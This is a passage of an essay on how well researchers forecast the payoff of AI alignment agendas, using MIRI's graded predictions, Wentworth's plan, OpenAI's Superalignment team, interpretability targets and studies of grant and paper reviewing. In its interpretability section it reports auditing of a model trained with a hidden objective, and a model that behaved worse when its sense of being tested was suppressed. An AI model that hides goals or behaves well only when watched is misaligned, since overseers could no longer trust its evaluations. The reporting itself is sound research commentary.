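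Most of the successful forecasts above are about quantities people had already been measuring for some time. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark score from this year's score and the recent rate of improvement. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even that didn't clearly beat the trend. This suggests that much of what forecasters get right comes from the trend, and a discovery usually doesn't have one, just as the number of proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem stayed at zero until the theorem was proved.

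Trends are also easier to predict because many people contribute to them. If one laboratory's idea fails, another's may work, and the total still grows at about the usual rate. A result that depends on one missing idea can't happen until someone finds it. Trends can still jump, though, as when Minerva raised a benchmark score by more than forty points in a day. The Olympiad gold medal was a single event, and forecasters thought it very unlikely to happen by 2025 even though it depended on skills people were already measuring.

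There is much less evidence on forecasts of single discoveries. Mathematical conjectures, as we saw, give a rough rate of success but no dates. Kahn and Wiener's list is mostly about inventions, and they got more than half of it wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes a forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but we can't judge from one outcome whether 60% was a good estimate.

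The payoff of an alignment agenda is more like a discovery, because it is the first result that an outsider can use. The comparison is close for agent foundations, because nobody has a yearly measure of how near researchers are to a useful theorem.

Progress in interpretability could be partly predictable from trends. Suppose researchers train models with hidden flaws and measure what share of the flaws their tools find. If the share rises from 20% to 35% to 50% over three years, and a company's safety team would start using a tool at 80%, a forecaster can extend the line and guess two more years. This guess assumes that finding planted flaws predicts finding real ones, and that the company would adopt the tool. Epoch AI's respondents were better at predicting scores than revenue, so a forecast of actual use based on scores should have a wide margin of error.

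People can also disagree about whether a predicted result has arrived. In January, Planned Obsolescence gave a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain their work well enough to write the paper. Planned Obsolescence called the outcome ambiguous. Alignment researchers agree less about what counts as a result than mathematicians do about what counts as a proof.

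### If surprise counts for AI, does it count for safety?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has used Wright and Fermi to argue that AGI seeming far away is no reason to feel safe. He says important technologies often seem decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people building them. Other people in alignment reply that this is just as true of their own work. They argue that a discouraged alignment researcher could be two years from an important result, just as Wilbur Wright was two years from flying when he thought it would take fifty.

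The reply is right about what the feeling of distance is worth. Suppose the base rate gives a safety result a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that researchers always think a result is decades away when it is, and that they think so nine times out of ten even when it is less than five years away. If they now say that it is decades away, the chance of a result within five years becomes

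(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.09

so their pessimism has lowered it only from 10% to 9%. The same calculation works for AGI. In neither case does the pessimism make an early result *more* likely than the base rate, and a list of surprises can easily leave that impression.

This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that researchers close to a result notice nine times out of ten. If they noticed half the time, their pessimism would lower the chance to about 5%. We can't estimate this rate from the anecdotes, since people remember Wright's pessimism only because he went on to fly. The clinical investigators' forecasts suggest that researchers know something about whether their own work will succeed, although a trial has a much clearer endpoint than an alignment agenda. Researchers can also be too optimistic, as Bhabha was when he thought fusion was near, so their optimism may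 be as poor a guide as their pessimism.

AGI and a safety result could both surprise us without being equally likely to come soon. Forecasters of AGI can use benchmark scores, which have often risen faster than people expected, as well as their sense of how far away it is. Far more people and money also go into making AI more capable than into making it safe. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year and the safety result has one of 2%. Either could arrive next year, and nobody could confidently give a date for either. But the safety result would come first only about one time in six, which is the probability to consider if it has to be ready before AGI.

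## How have alignment researchers' own forecasts turned out?

Alignment researchers rarely publish checkable forecasts of their own progress, and some of the field's best-known "failed predictions" were targets. A target is a date or number that people choose to work towards, sometimes because it is ambitious, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. For example, MIRI had set a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019, but its *2018 in review* (2019) puts the most likely number at six to eight, so seven hires would have missed the target but been consistent with the forecast.

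A lab can sensibly set a target it has a 20% chance of meeting, if trying to meet it speeds up the work. Missing such a target doesn't show that the lab's leaders are bad at predicting research, unless they also said how likely they thought success was.

### MIRI's yearly grades

The longest series of real forecasts comes from MIRI. Each year from 2015 to 2018, one of its researchers predicted how much progress it would make in each of its research areas. Nate Soares made the predictions for the first three years, and he and his colleague Scott Garrabrant later graded the results. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the predictions and grades on a scale where 1 means "limited" progress, 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". In the table, the prediction comes first and the result second.

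| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Logical uncertainty concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Vingean reflection concerns how an agent can trust the reasoning of a successor smarter than itself. Error tolerance concerns how to build systems that people can still correct after making design mistakes, and value specification concerns how to tell a system what people value.

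Soares predicted eight of the fifteen grades exactly. Four results were better than he predicted and three were worse, so he wasn't too optimistic overall, unlike the clinical investigators who forecast their own trials. The correlation between his predictions and the results is about 0.35, but with only fifteen cases, chance alone would produce one at least that high about one time in ten.

A cruder rule, predicting that each area will get the same grade as the year before, was slightly more accurate than Soares for 2016 and 2017. Both get five of the ten grades exactly right, but the rule's errors add up to seven points and his to ten. His best prediction was that logical uncertainty would slow down in 2017 after two years of sizable progress, which the rule gets wrong by three points.

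Soares's worst predictions were about Vingean reflection. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) explains that the area had seen no major advance for years, so MIRI planned to give it less attention. Then Garrabrant and his colleagues developed logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements much as a market sets prices that no trader can reliably exploit. They developed it to address logical uncertainty, but it also solved a number of open problems in Vingean reflection. MIRI made less progress than Soares had predicted on error tolerance and value specification, both of which it had planned to push in 2016. MIRI blames the early state of the work and the time its researchers spent writing up results.

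Soares's predictions partly followed MIRI's plans. For example, he expected modest progress in 2015 in every area except value specification, which was a low priority that year, according to a strategy update by MIRI (2016). But in 2016, the area MIRI meant to neglect did better than the two it meant to focus on, which gives some support to the sceptic's premise that breakthroughs are undirected. Logical uncertainty is a counterexample. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reports that progress there exceeded expectations in 2015, and Soares correctly predicted sizable progress for 2016.

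The grades are open to doubt because MIRI graded its own work. Open Philanthropy had its advisers and eight academics review five of the results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered its best, and concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. MIRI gave itself top marks for logical uncertainty in both years. Open Philanthropy did make a larger grant in 2017, partly because an outside machine learning researcher thought highly of logical induction. The grades may be good enough to compare one MIRI area with another, but an outsider can't use them to judge how far any area has got. They also don't measure payoff. Logical induction was MIRI's best result of the period, but it is still theory, and engineers don't use it to make AI systems safer.

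In 2018 Garrabrant took over the predictions and covered a new set of five areas. He predicted the right grade for two and too high a grade for three. He could count only published work, and MIRI kept more of its research private that year than he had expected, so his errors came partly from misjudging MIRI's secrecy rather than its research. MIRI then stopped registering predictions because it couldn't tell what it would disclose.

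One of the two grades he predicted correctly was a 2, "weak-to-modest", for subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping parts of an AI system from pursuing goals of their own. The grade was based largely on a then unpublished paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization". Other alignment researchers adopted the paper's vocabulary, and the paper probably influenced the field more than anything else MIRI graded that year. So a correct forecast of a grade can be a poor guide to how much a result will matter.

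### The work MIRI did not forecast

The yearly grades left out the work that MIRI's leaders were most excited about, a set of mostly private projects they had started in 2017. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes one aim as finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" to replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's neural networks. Soares wanted systems whose reasoning people could follow and align from the start.

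In its public reports on these projects, MIRI described its progress in general terms, without dates or probabilities. It called its progress in 2018 "steady and significant", in line with its high expectations, though significantly slower than it would have liked. In December 2019, it again reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

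The 2018 report gave funders little warning of this, since "slower than we'd like" describes almost every research project. Funders also couldn't check the accuracy of MIRI's leaders' forecasts later, because the leaders hadn't said how likely they thought success was or when they expected it.

Lack of money doesn't explain the failure. MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018 and about twice that in 2020. Soares said he didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. A forecaster would draw a different lesson from each. If MIRI executed a good idea badly, another group might still succeed with it, but if the theory was flawed, someone might have been able to see that in 2017.

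Soares also said they gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. If people come to think they have less time, a project can fail in this sense even though its payoff time hasn't grown. Some staff kept trying to rescue the 2017 ideas. MIRI as a whole later turned towards policy and outreach, and readers of its strategy update (MIRI, 2024) approved of the change.

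### The Plan

John Wentworth, who studies agent foundations outside MIRI, has kept the most detailed record of forecasts of any individual. In December 2021 he published *The Plan*, in which he gave his approach to alignment a "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", meaning before AGI. His median estimate for AGI was ten to fifteen years away. He also expected the field to move from a preparadigmatic state to one with a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years, or by about December 2026. He based this estimate on eyeballing the rate of progress and a gut feeling about how close the concepts were to being right.

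The approach centres on natural abstractions. Wentworth thinks that many different minds, human or artificial, will arrive at the same concepts because the world itself makes some summaries more useful than others. His standard example is a gas. Its molecules collide chaotically, so most information about their individual motions soon becomes useless for prediction. Only a few quantities, such as the gas's total energy, its volume and the number of molecules, remain useful to any observer. If researchers could compute such summaries in general, they could look for them inside a neural network and check whether it has a concept of a tree, or of human values.

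Wentworth's statements are forecasts, not targets. In *The Plan* (2023), he explains that he isn't trying to make any particular plan come true. He treats plans as possible routes and works on obstacles that many of them share. (He also says that his choice of work barely depends on when AGI will arrive.)

Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. In *The Plan* (2022), he reports that this "basically didn't happen". He and another researcher tried and failed to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells that switch on and off. A narrower experiment on an image-generating network worked well, but he later said the network was a small one trained on handwritten digits.

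Even so, he thought he was slightly ahead of schedule. He said his private estimate in 2021 had been eight years, with about three to work out the core concepts and five to make them work in practice. The even odds he gave in public allowed for things going worse than he privately expected. After a year, theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, which he admitted could mean the theory was losing touch with reality.

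Wentworth also thought a paradigm was forming, because two other well-known theorists, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, had arrived at roughly the same problem as he had. He gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

Something like that seemed to be happening in 2023 and 2024, when many interpretability researchers were trying to break networks' internal activity down into meaningful pieces. But it wasn't the convergence Wentworth had in mind, and in *The Plan* (2024) he wrote that he had "largely given up" hope that the field would soon become paradigmatic. He now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. Forecasts made at 40% often miss, but his optimism in 2021 had depended largely on the field becoming paradigmatic.

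Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell estimated in 2024 that they would need to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. Wentworth thought AGI would take about ten years if the excitement about the newest models was overblown. If being on track meant finishing in that time, they would have needed 30 to 40 years at their existing pace, compared with the eight years Wentworth had privately estimated in 2021.

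He thought the increase was plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He also expected another AI winter within a year or so if the excitement was overblown, but no winter came. If AI systems could instead soon improve themselves, he thought only two or three years were left.

Turning the theory into something useful has been the hardest part. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would let people change human-interpretable parts of a picture, such as the position of one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little about why. They now consider the project a major mistake.

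The theory has gone better. Wentworth's main result is the natural latent, a summary of a system that meets two conditions. Once you know the summary, different parts of the system carry no further information about each other, and you can recover the summary from any of several parts. The energy of a gas roughly meets both conditions, because you can estimate it from many different small regions. Natural latents let the theory handle approximate cases, which had been its biggest mathematical problem. Wentworth says that he and Lorell have achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

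In the latest update to *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) calls natural latents a "major foothold" and says the main task is to find the next one. He describes the search as "wide open" and gives no new date or probability.

Some readers think Wentworth has misjudged how close he is. One commenter on the 2025 update, who hadn't followed the work closely since mid-2024, argued that he jumps from a few examples to a general theory and should study particular words and concepts in detail first. A second said that Wentworth and Lorell understand some toy cases better but wrongly think they are close to a definitive theory of concepts, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. Both also praised Wentworth. The second commenter ranked him, judging by published work, among the ten or so people who best understand alignment, and the first defended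 his work as much better than most academic philosophy on the subject. Forecasting when research will pay off requires an estimate of how much work is left, and informed readers who respect the same results can disagree completely about that estimate.

With two months of the five years left, the forecast about the field looks clearly wrong. Researchers still disagree about whether even interpretability has a paradigm, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that only one to ten people work full-time on the topic. Wentworth hedged in 2021, saying he at least expected to have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not others adopted it. That is harder to judge, but he describes his next step as wide open, so he probably doesn't have the roadmap he expected. It is too early to score the better-than-even odds of solving alignment before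 AGI.

Wentworth may have been right in his more basic expectation that different minds converge on the same concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which Shallow Review lists under natural abstractions, argues that different AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If correct, this fits his expectation, though he could still have been far too optimistic about how soon anyone would be able to use the idea.

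### OpenAI's four years

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work.

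The four years were a target. The announcement called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success wasn't guaranteed, but it gave no probability. It also didn't say what would count as solving the core problems, although the team planned to convince other machine learning researchers that it had solved them.

The team had one notable result in its first half-year, an experiment reported in December 2023 in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. This was a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 learned to do much better than its supervisor, and with some extra techniques it came close to GPT-3.5.

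In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, about ten months into the four years. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20%. Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar research.

This was a failure of organisation, and it tells us almost nothing about whether the team could have met its target. To a funder, though, a result that never arrives because a company closes the team is as useless as one that never arrives because the theory was wrong. She should therefore estimate two probabilities and multiply them. If she thinks a team has a 30% chance of succeeding if it keeps its staff and computing power for four years, and a 50% chance of keeping them, the chance that it succeeds on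 schedule is about 15%. (The team might still succeed with less support, which would raise the figure a little.)

Researchers who know a lot about the technical problem may know little about the second probability. OpenAI's employees were arguably better placed than most to judge it, but even they might not have foreseen that both leaders would leave within a year.

### Interpretability's dates

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave both a target and a forecast for interpretability in his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's forecast, which people quote less often than the target, was that it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He said he would bet strongly on this, but he worried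 that AI might advance too fast for interpretability to be ready.

Anthropic has less than three months left to meet the target if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost fifteen if it means before the year ends. Amodei didn't say which problems count, what share makes "most" or how often a tool can fail and still be reliable, so two people could look at the same tools and disagree about whether Anthropic had succeeded.

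There has been some progress towards it. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that it had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. That September, Anthropic used interpretability for the first time in a pre-release alignment assessment, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it sometimes behaved worse, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the tests.

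That assessment helped a company judge the safety of a real product, which on a generous reading is a payoff. But interpretability researchers were still running the tools themselves, so it doesn't count if a payoff requires use by someone outside the agenda. Either way, it is far from reliably detecting most problems. The 2026 review of four common families of methods, mentioned earlier, found none that was falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

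Sparse autoencoders show that a correct forecast about research can be a poor guide to how useful the research will be. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can understand. In October 2023, after trying this on a tiny language model, Anthropic said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. It was right about the next step, and by May 2024 its researchers had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

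But in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical test, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen in training. Although the engineering had succeeded, classifiers built on the autoencoders' features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

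In December 2025, the same team announced a broader change. It would stop aiming for a complete account of how models work, choose problems that matter directly for safety, and measure progress on concrete tasks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, publicly defended the more ambitious goal the same month. Part of the field has therefore changed its stated goal, and a 2022 forecast about "interpretability" may not refer to quite the same research today. Such changes can also make a payoff come earlier, since a team that aims for usable tools may produce one sooner than a team that aims for full understanding.

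The most exact forecasts about interpretability come from a critic, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT. In early May 2024, he predicted what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. He gave 99%, 95% and 80% to three fairly easy results, such as people looking at features and finding them meaningful. He gave between 5% and 25% to each of seven harder ones, such as fixing a harmful behaviour about as well as standard methods do. The paper came out later that month with all three easy results and none of the harder ones.

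Casper concluded that the paper fell short of his expectations. He scored it by adding 1 − *p* points for each result it contained, where *p* is the probability he had given that result, and subtracting *p* points for each result it lacked. The three easy results added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points. The probabilities of the seven missing results add up to 1.00, so the total was −0.74.

His forecasts were better than his disappointment suggests. On average, he had expected one of the seven hard results to appear, and if the results were independent, there was about a one in three chance that none would. He also ranked all the results that appeared higher than any that didn't. The average squared gap between his probabilities and the outcomes was about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. But he was predicting the contents of a single paper a few weeks ahead, from a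 team whose earlier work he knew well.

### A small and self-selected sample

Only one of these agenda-level forecasts, Wentworth's five years, is close to a clean test of whether researchers can predict a major change in their field. Suppose a funder doesn't know whether alignment researchers who expect something within five years are right 60% of the time or 20% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. A miss has a 40% chance if the first is true and an 80% chance if the second is. After one miss, she should put the chance that they are right only 20% of the time at

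(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

That is a real change, but it is far from proof that such forecasts are worthless. The same calculation can't be done for MIRI's private projects, because MIRI gave no deadline. OpenAI disbanded its team before anyone could tell whether it would meet its target, and the date Amodei forecast hasn't passed.

The people who make these forecasts are also self-selected. Suppose a hundred people honestly estimate how soon research on natural abstractions will pay off, and their errors average out to zero. Those with the earliest dates are the most likely to spend years on the subject and publish a plan, so their forecasts will be too optimistic as a group even though the full hundred were unbiased. A funder who mostly hears from people about their own agendas should therefore expect some optimism. That wouldn't show that alignment researchers in general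 are optimistic, and the same selection could happen in any field.

The successful forecasts were mostly about research results up to about a year ahead. MIRI foresaw a year of sizable progress on logical uncertainty, Anthropic scaled up its autoencoders as it expected to, and Casper predicted roughly what a paper would contain. The clearest misses were about what people would be able to do with the results, or about the whole field over several years. Shorter forecasts have often done better in other fields too, but with so few cases here, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from forecasting further ahead and how much from forecasting what the results would be useful for.

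We also can't tell from the record how well researchers distinguish promising agendas from unpromising ones. Wentworth made forecasts about his own agenda, Amodei made forecasts about one that his company funds, and neither gave comparable dates for the alternatives. MIRI's table of fifteen grades comes closest to a test, but in it Soares compared only five parts of a single agenda, and he and Garrabrant graded the results themselves.

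## Can agendas be ranked even if they cannot be dated?

A forecaster can often rank two agendas correctly even if she can't predict when either will pay off, as the earlier example with hazard rates of 6% and 3% showed. The further apart the agendas are, the more uncertain she can be about each and still rank them correctly. It is harder to tell whether experts know enough to rank agendas, and most of the evidence comes from outside alignment.

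### Two agendas with very uncertain dates

Suppose one agenda has a median payoff time of 3 years and another has a median of 10, and both payoff times follow lognormal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm. The middle 80% of the first agenda's distribution then runs from about 0.8 to 11 years. A forecast of three years for that agenda would be wrong by more than 30%, the margin that Mullins allowed, about three times in four. Yet the first agenda would pay off before the second about 80% of the time.

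To get that figure, take the logarithm of each payoff time. The two logarithms follow bell curves centred on ln 3 and ln 10, and both have standard deviation σ. If the agendas are independent, the difference between the logarithms also follows a bell curve, centred on ln(10/3) ≈ 1.20, with standard deviation σ√2. The first agenda pays off first whenever the difference is positive, which has probability

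Φ( ln(10/3) / (σ√2) )

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*.

| σ | Middle 80% for the first agenda | Middle 80% for the second agenda | Chance that the first pays off first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 5.7 years | 5.3 to 19 years | 96% |
| 1 | 0.8 to 11 years | 2.8 to 36 years | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 39 years | 0.8 to 130 years | 66% |

In the last row, the first agenda could plausibly take anywhere from three months to four decades to pay off, but the ranking is still correct about two-thirds of the time.

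Real agendas aren't fully independent. Better AI research tools would probably speed up both, and a collapse in funding would slow both down. Such shared surprises make the dates harder to predict but have little effect on the order. If the logarithms of the two agendas' times to payoff have a correlation of 0.5 and σ is 1, the first agenda pays off first 89% of the time, although each range of dates is as wide as before.

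The formula also assumes that both agendas eventually pay off. Suppose the first has a 50% chance of never paying off and the second a 20% chance. With σ = 1, the second is then more likely to pay off first (48% to 42%), even though the first would probably be faster if both worked. In the remaining 10% of cases, neither pays off.

The ranking depends most on the assumption that the medians are right. If the estimates of 3 and 10 years are noise, the ranking is no better than chance. If only half of the gap between their logarithms is real, better estimates would be about 4.1 and 7.4 years, and the chance that the first agenda pays off sooner falls from 80% to 66%. A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still deny that anybody knows the medians, so we need to look at how well experts have ranked research in the past.

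### Grant reviewers

The largest test comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of scientists score the applications in their field, and the NIH converts each score into a percentile, with 0 as the best. It then funds applications roughly in order until the money runs out. In a 2015 paper, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these percentiles with later results for 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008.

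Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had considered in the same year. They adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, degrees and institution, because a committee could look perceptive just by favouring people with good records. A score about ten percentile points worse was still associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The difference was larger for the most cited work, with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. So the reviewers had noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

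Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more cited half was compared with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better percentile only 54% of the time. Grants at percentile 2 or better did tend to be cited more, but of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 334 produced no citations.

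The range of scores doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Fang and colleagues give it as one reason, because Li and Agha included many grants that would have no chance of funding today, and it's easier to tell a good proposal from a poor one than from a slightly better one. But even within the top 20 percentiles, each extra point went with 9.6 fewer citations, roughly 3% of the average of 291 in Li and Agha's data. That is at least as steep as the 2% fall per point they found across the whole range before adjusting for anything. A rough calculation from their figures also suggests that the percentile explained only about 1% of the variation across the whole range.

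The two teams disagree mostly because Li and Agha measured how much the average grant improves as the score improves, while Fang and colleagues measured how well the score predicts what a single grant will produce. Citations to individual grants vary so much, with a standard deviation of 574 around that average of 291, that a 15% difference in the average is almost impossible to see when comparing two grants.

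Fang and colleagues also suspect that some of the correlation is an artefact. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition for grants increased, so recent grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations. This could affect their own figures, which they couldn't adjust for the year of the award, but it can't explain Li and Agha's main result, because Li and Agha compared grants from the same year.

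Earlier studies of the NIH found even less predictive power. *Research Funding*, which argues for awarding some grants by lottery, cites one study of just over 400 grants and another of 1,492, and in both, scores predicted productivity poorly. If scores explain 1% of the variation, the true correlation is about 0.1, and a study of 400 grants would miss it about half the time. The larger study should usually have detected it, so reviewers at that institute may really have been worse than average.

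The NIH can benefit from weak rankings because it funds thousands of grants, so small advantages add up. A funder of ten alignment agendas would also benefit on average, but she could never tell from the results whether the advice had been good. Even with two groups of 100 grants whose expected citations differed by 15%, luck alone would shift the gap between their averages by about 28% of the mean, nearly twice the real difference.

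### Conference reviewers

Reviewing finished papers should be easier than reviewing proposals, since reviewers can see the results. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the reviewing for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with under a quarter if they had chosen at random.

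The conference's organisers ran a similar experiment in 2021 and got much the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports that a different committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

To find out where the disagreement comes from, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score for a paper into three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal view of the paper

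The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After adjusting for reviewers' leniency, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the papers had about seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the quality score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 means roughly that, of two papers picked at random, the one with the higher score gets more citations 57% of the time. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

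Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Li and Agha found nearly the reverse. NIH scores were most informative among the best proposals and didn't help to screen out work that few people would cite. The difference may come from what the reviewers had to judge. The NeurIPS quality score covers rigour as well as importance, and a paper can be rigorous without being important. A separate score for whether a paper might have a major impact did somewhat better among accepted papers, with a correlation with citations of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations.

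### Picking the better of two ideas

Citations are a poor measure of whether an idea works. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses a more objective test. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, so the comparison is likely to be fair. The forecaster reads a description of each idea, with the results removed, and predicts which one did better on a given set of benchmarks. The winner is the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. The test excludes ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

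Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics including alignment, judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority vote of each five-person panel was correct for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as guessing.

The panels' members agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins, since each person is part of the majority they are compared with. Wen and colleagues point out that conference reviewers show similar agreement. They also took the best expert on each topic and got 60% accuracy, which they treat as an upper limit on human accuracy. But they picked those experts using the same pairs they scored them on, so the 60% isn't good evidence of skill. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five independent coin-tossers would average about 69%.

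Language models did better, but only after training. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that searches for related papers from before June 2024. In every test pair, at least one idea came out after that date, so the answer couldn't have been in the model's training data. The trained model got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Without training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as well.

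The human result is weak evidence because the sample was small and deliberately hard. Someone guessing on 45 pairs will usually get between 16 and 29 right, a range that includes both the panels' 22 and the trained model's 29. Panels with a true accuracy of 60% would score 22 or less about one time in twelve. The trained model's accuracy fell by more than twelve points on these pairs, so they were probably harder than most. We can't conclude that experts can't predict at all which methods will work, though they didn't do very well on these pairs.

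The result for untrained models also looks worse than it is. Wen and colleagues asked each model about every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted conflicting answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score about 25%, so a score near 50% may reflect some skill. Later work is more favourable to untrained models. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites studies in which language models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance, and asks five newer models to predict the actual scores of 288 ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tries to train much smaller models to pick winners, using pairs from public leaderboards.

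The 77% accuracy matters most for the sceptic's argument, because no amount of training would have produced it on 1,585 pairs if research outcomes were pure noise before anyone ran the experiments. Wen and colleagues checked for several shortcuts. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won, and attaching a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't make the model favour it. They also had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas. Across the 289 they could test, accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% where it gave the wrong one. So the model may use some shortcuts, but they don't account for most of its success.

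Published papers may still be easier to predict than research in general, because authors rarely publish ideas that failed. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the model on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and a standard method. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each new idea, so the sample is small, and even a modest ability to rank ideas beforehand would save a lot of work.

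### Specialists' rankings of safety research

Nobody can yet check a ranking of safety research against the results, but we can see how far specialists agree. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. They rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and on tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions.

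| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Average variance of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.44 |
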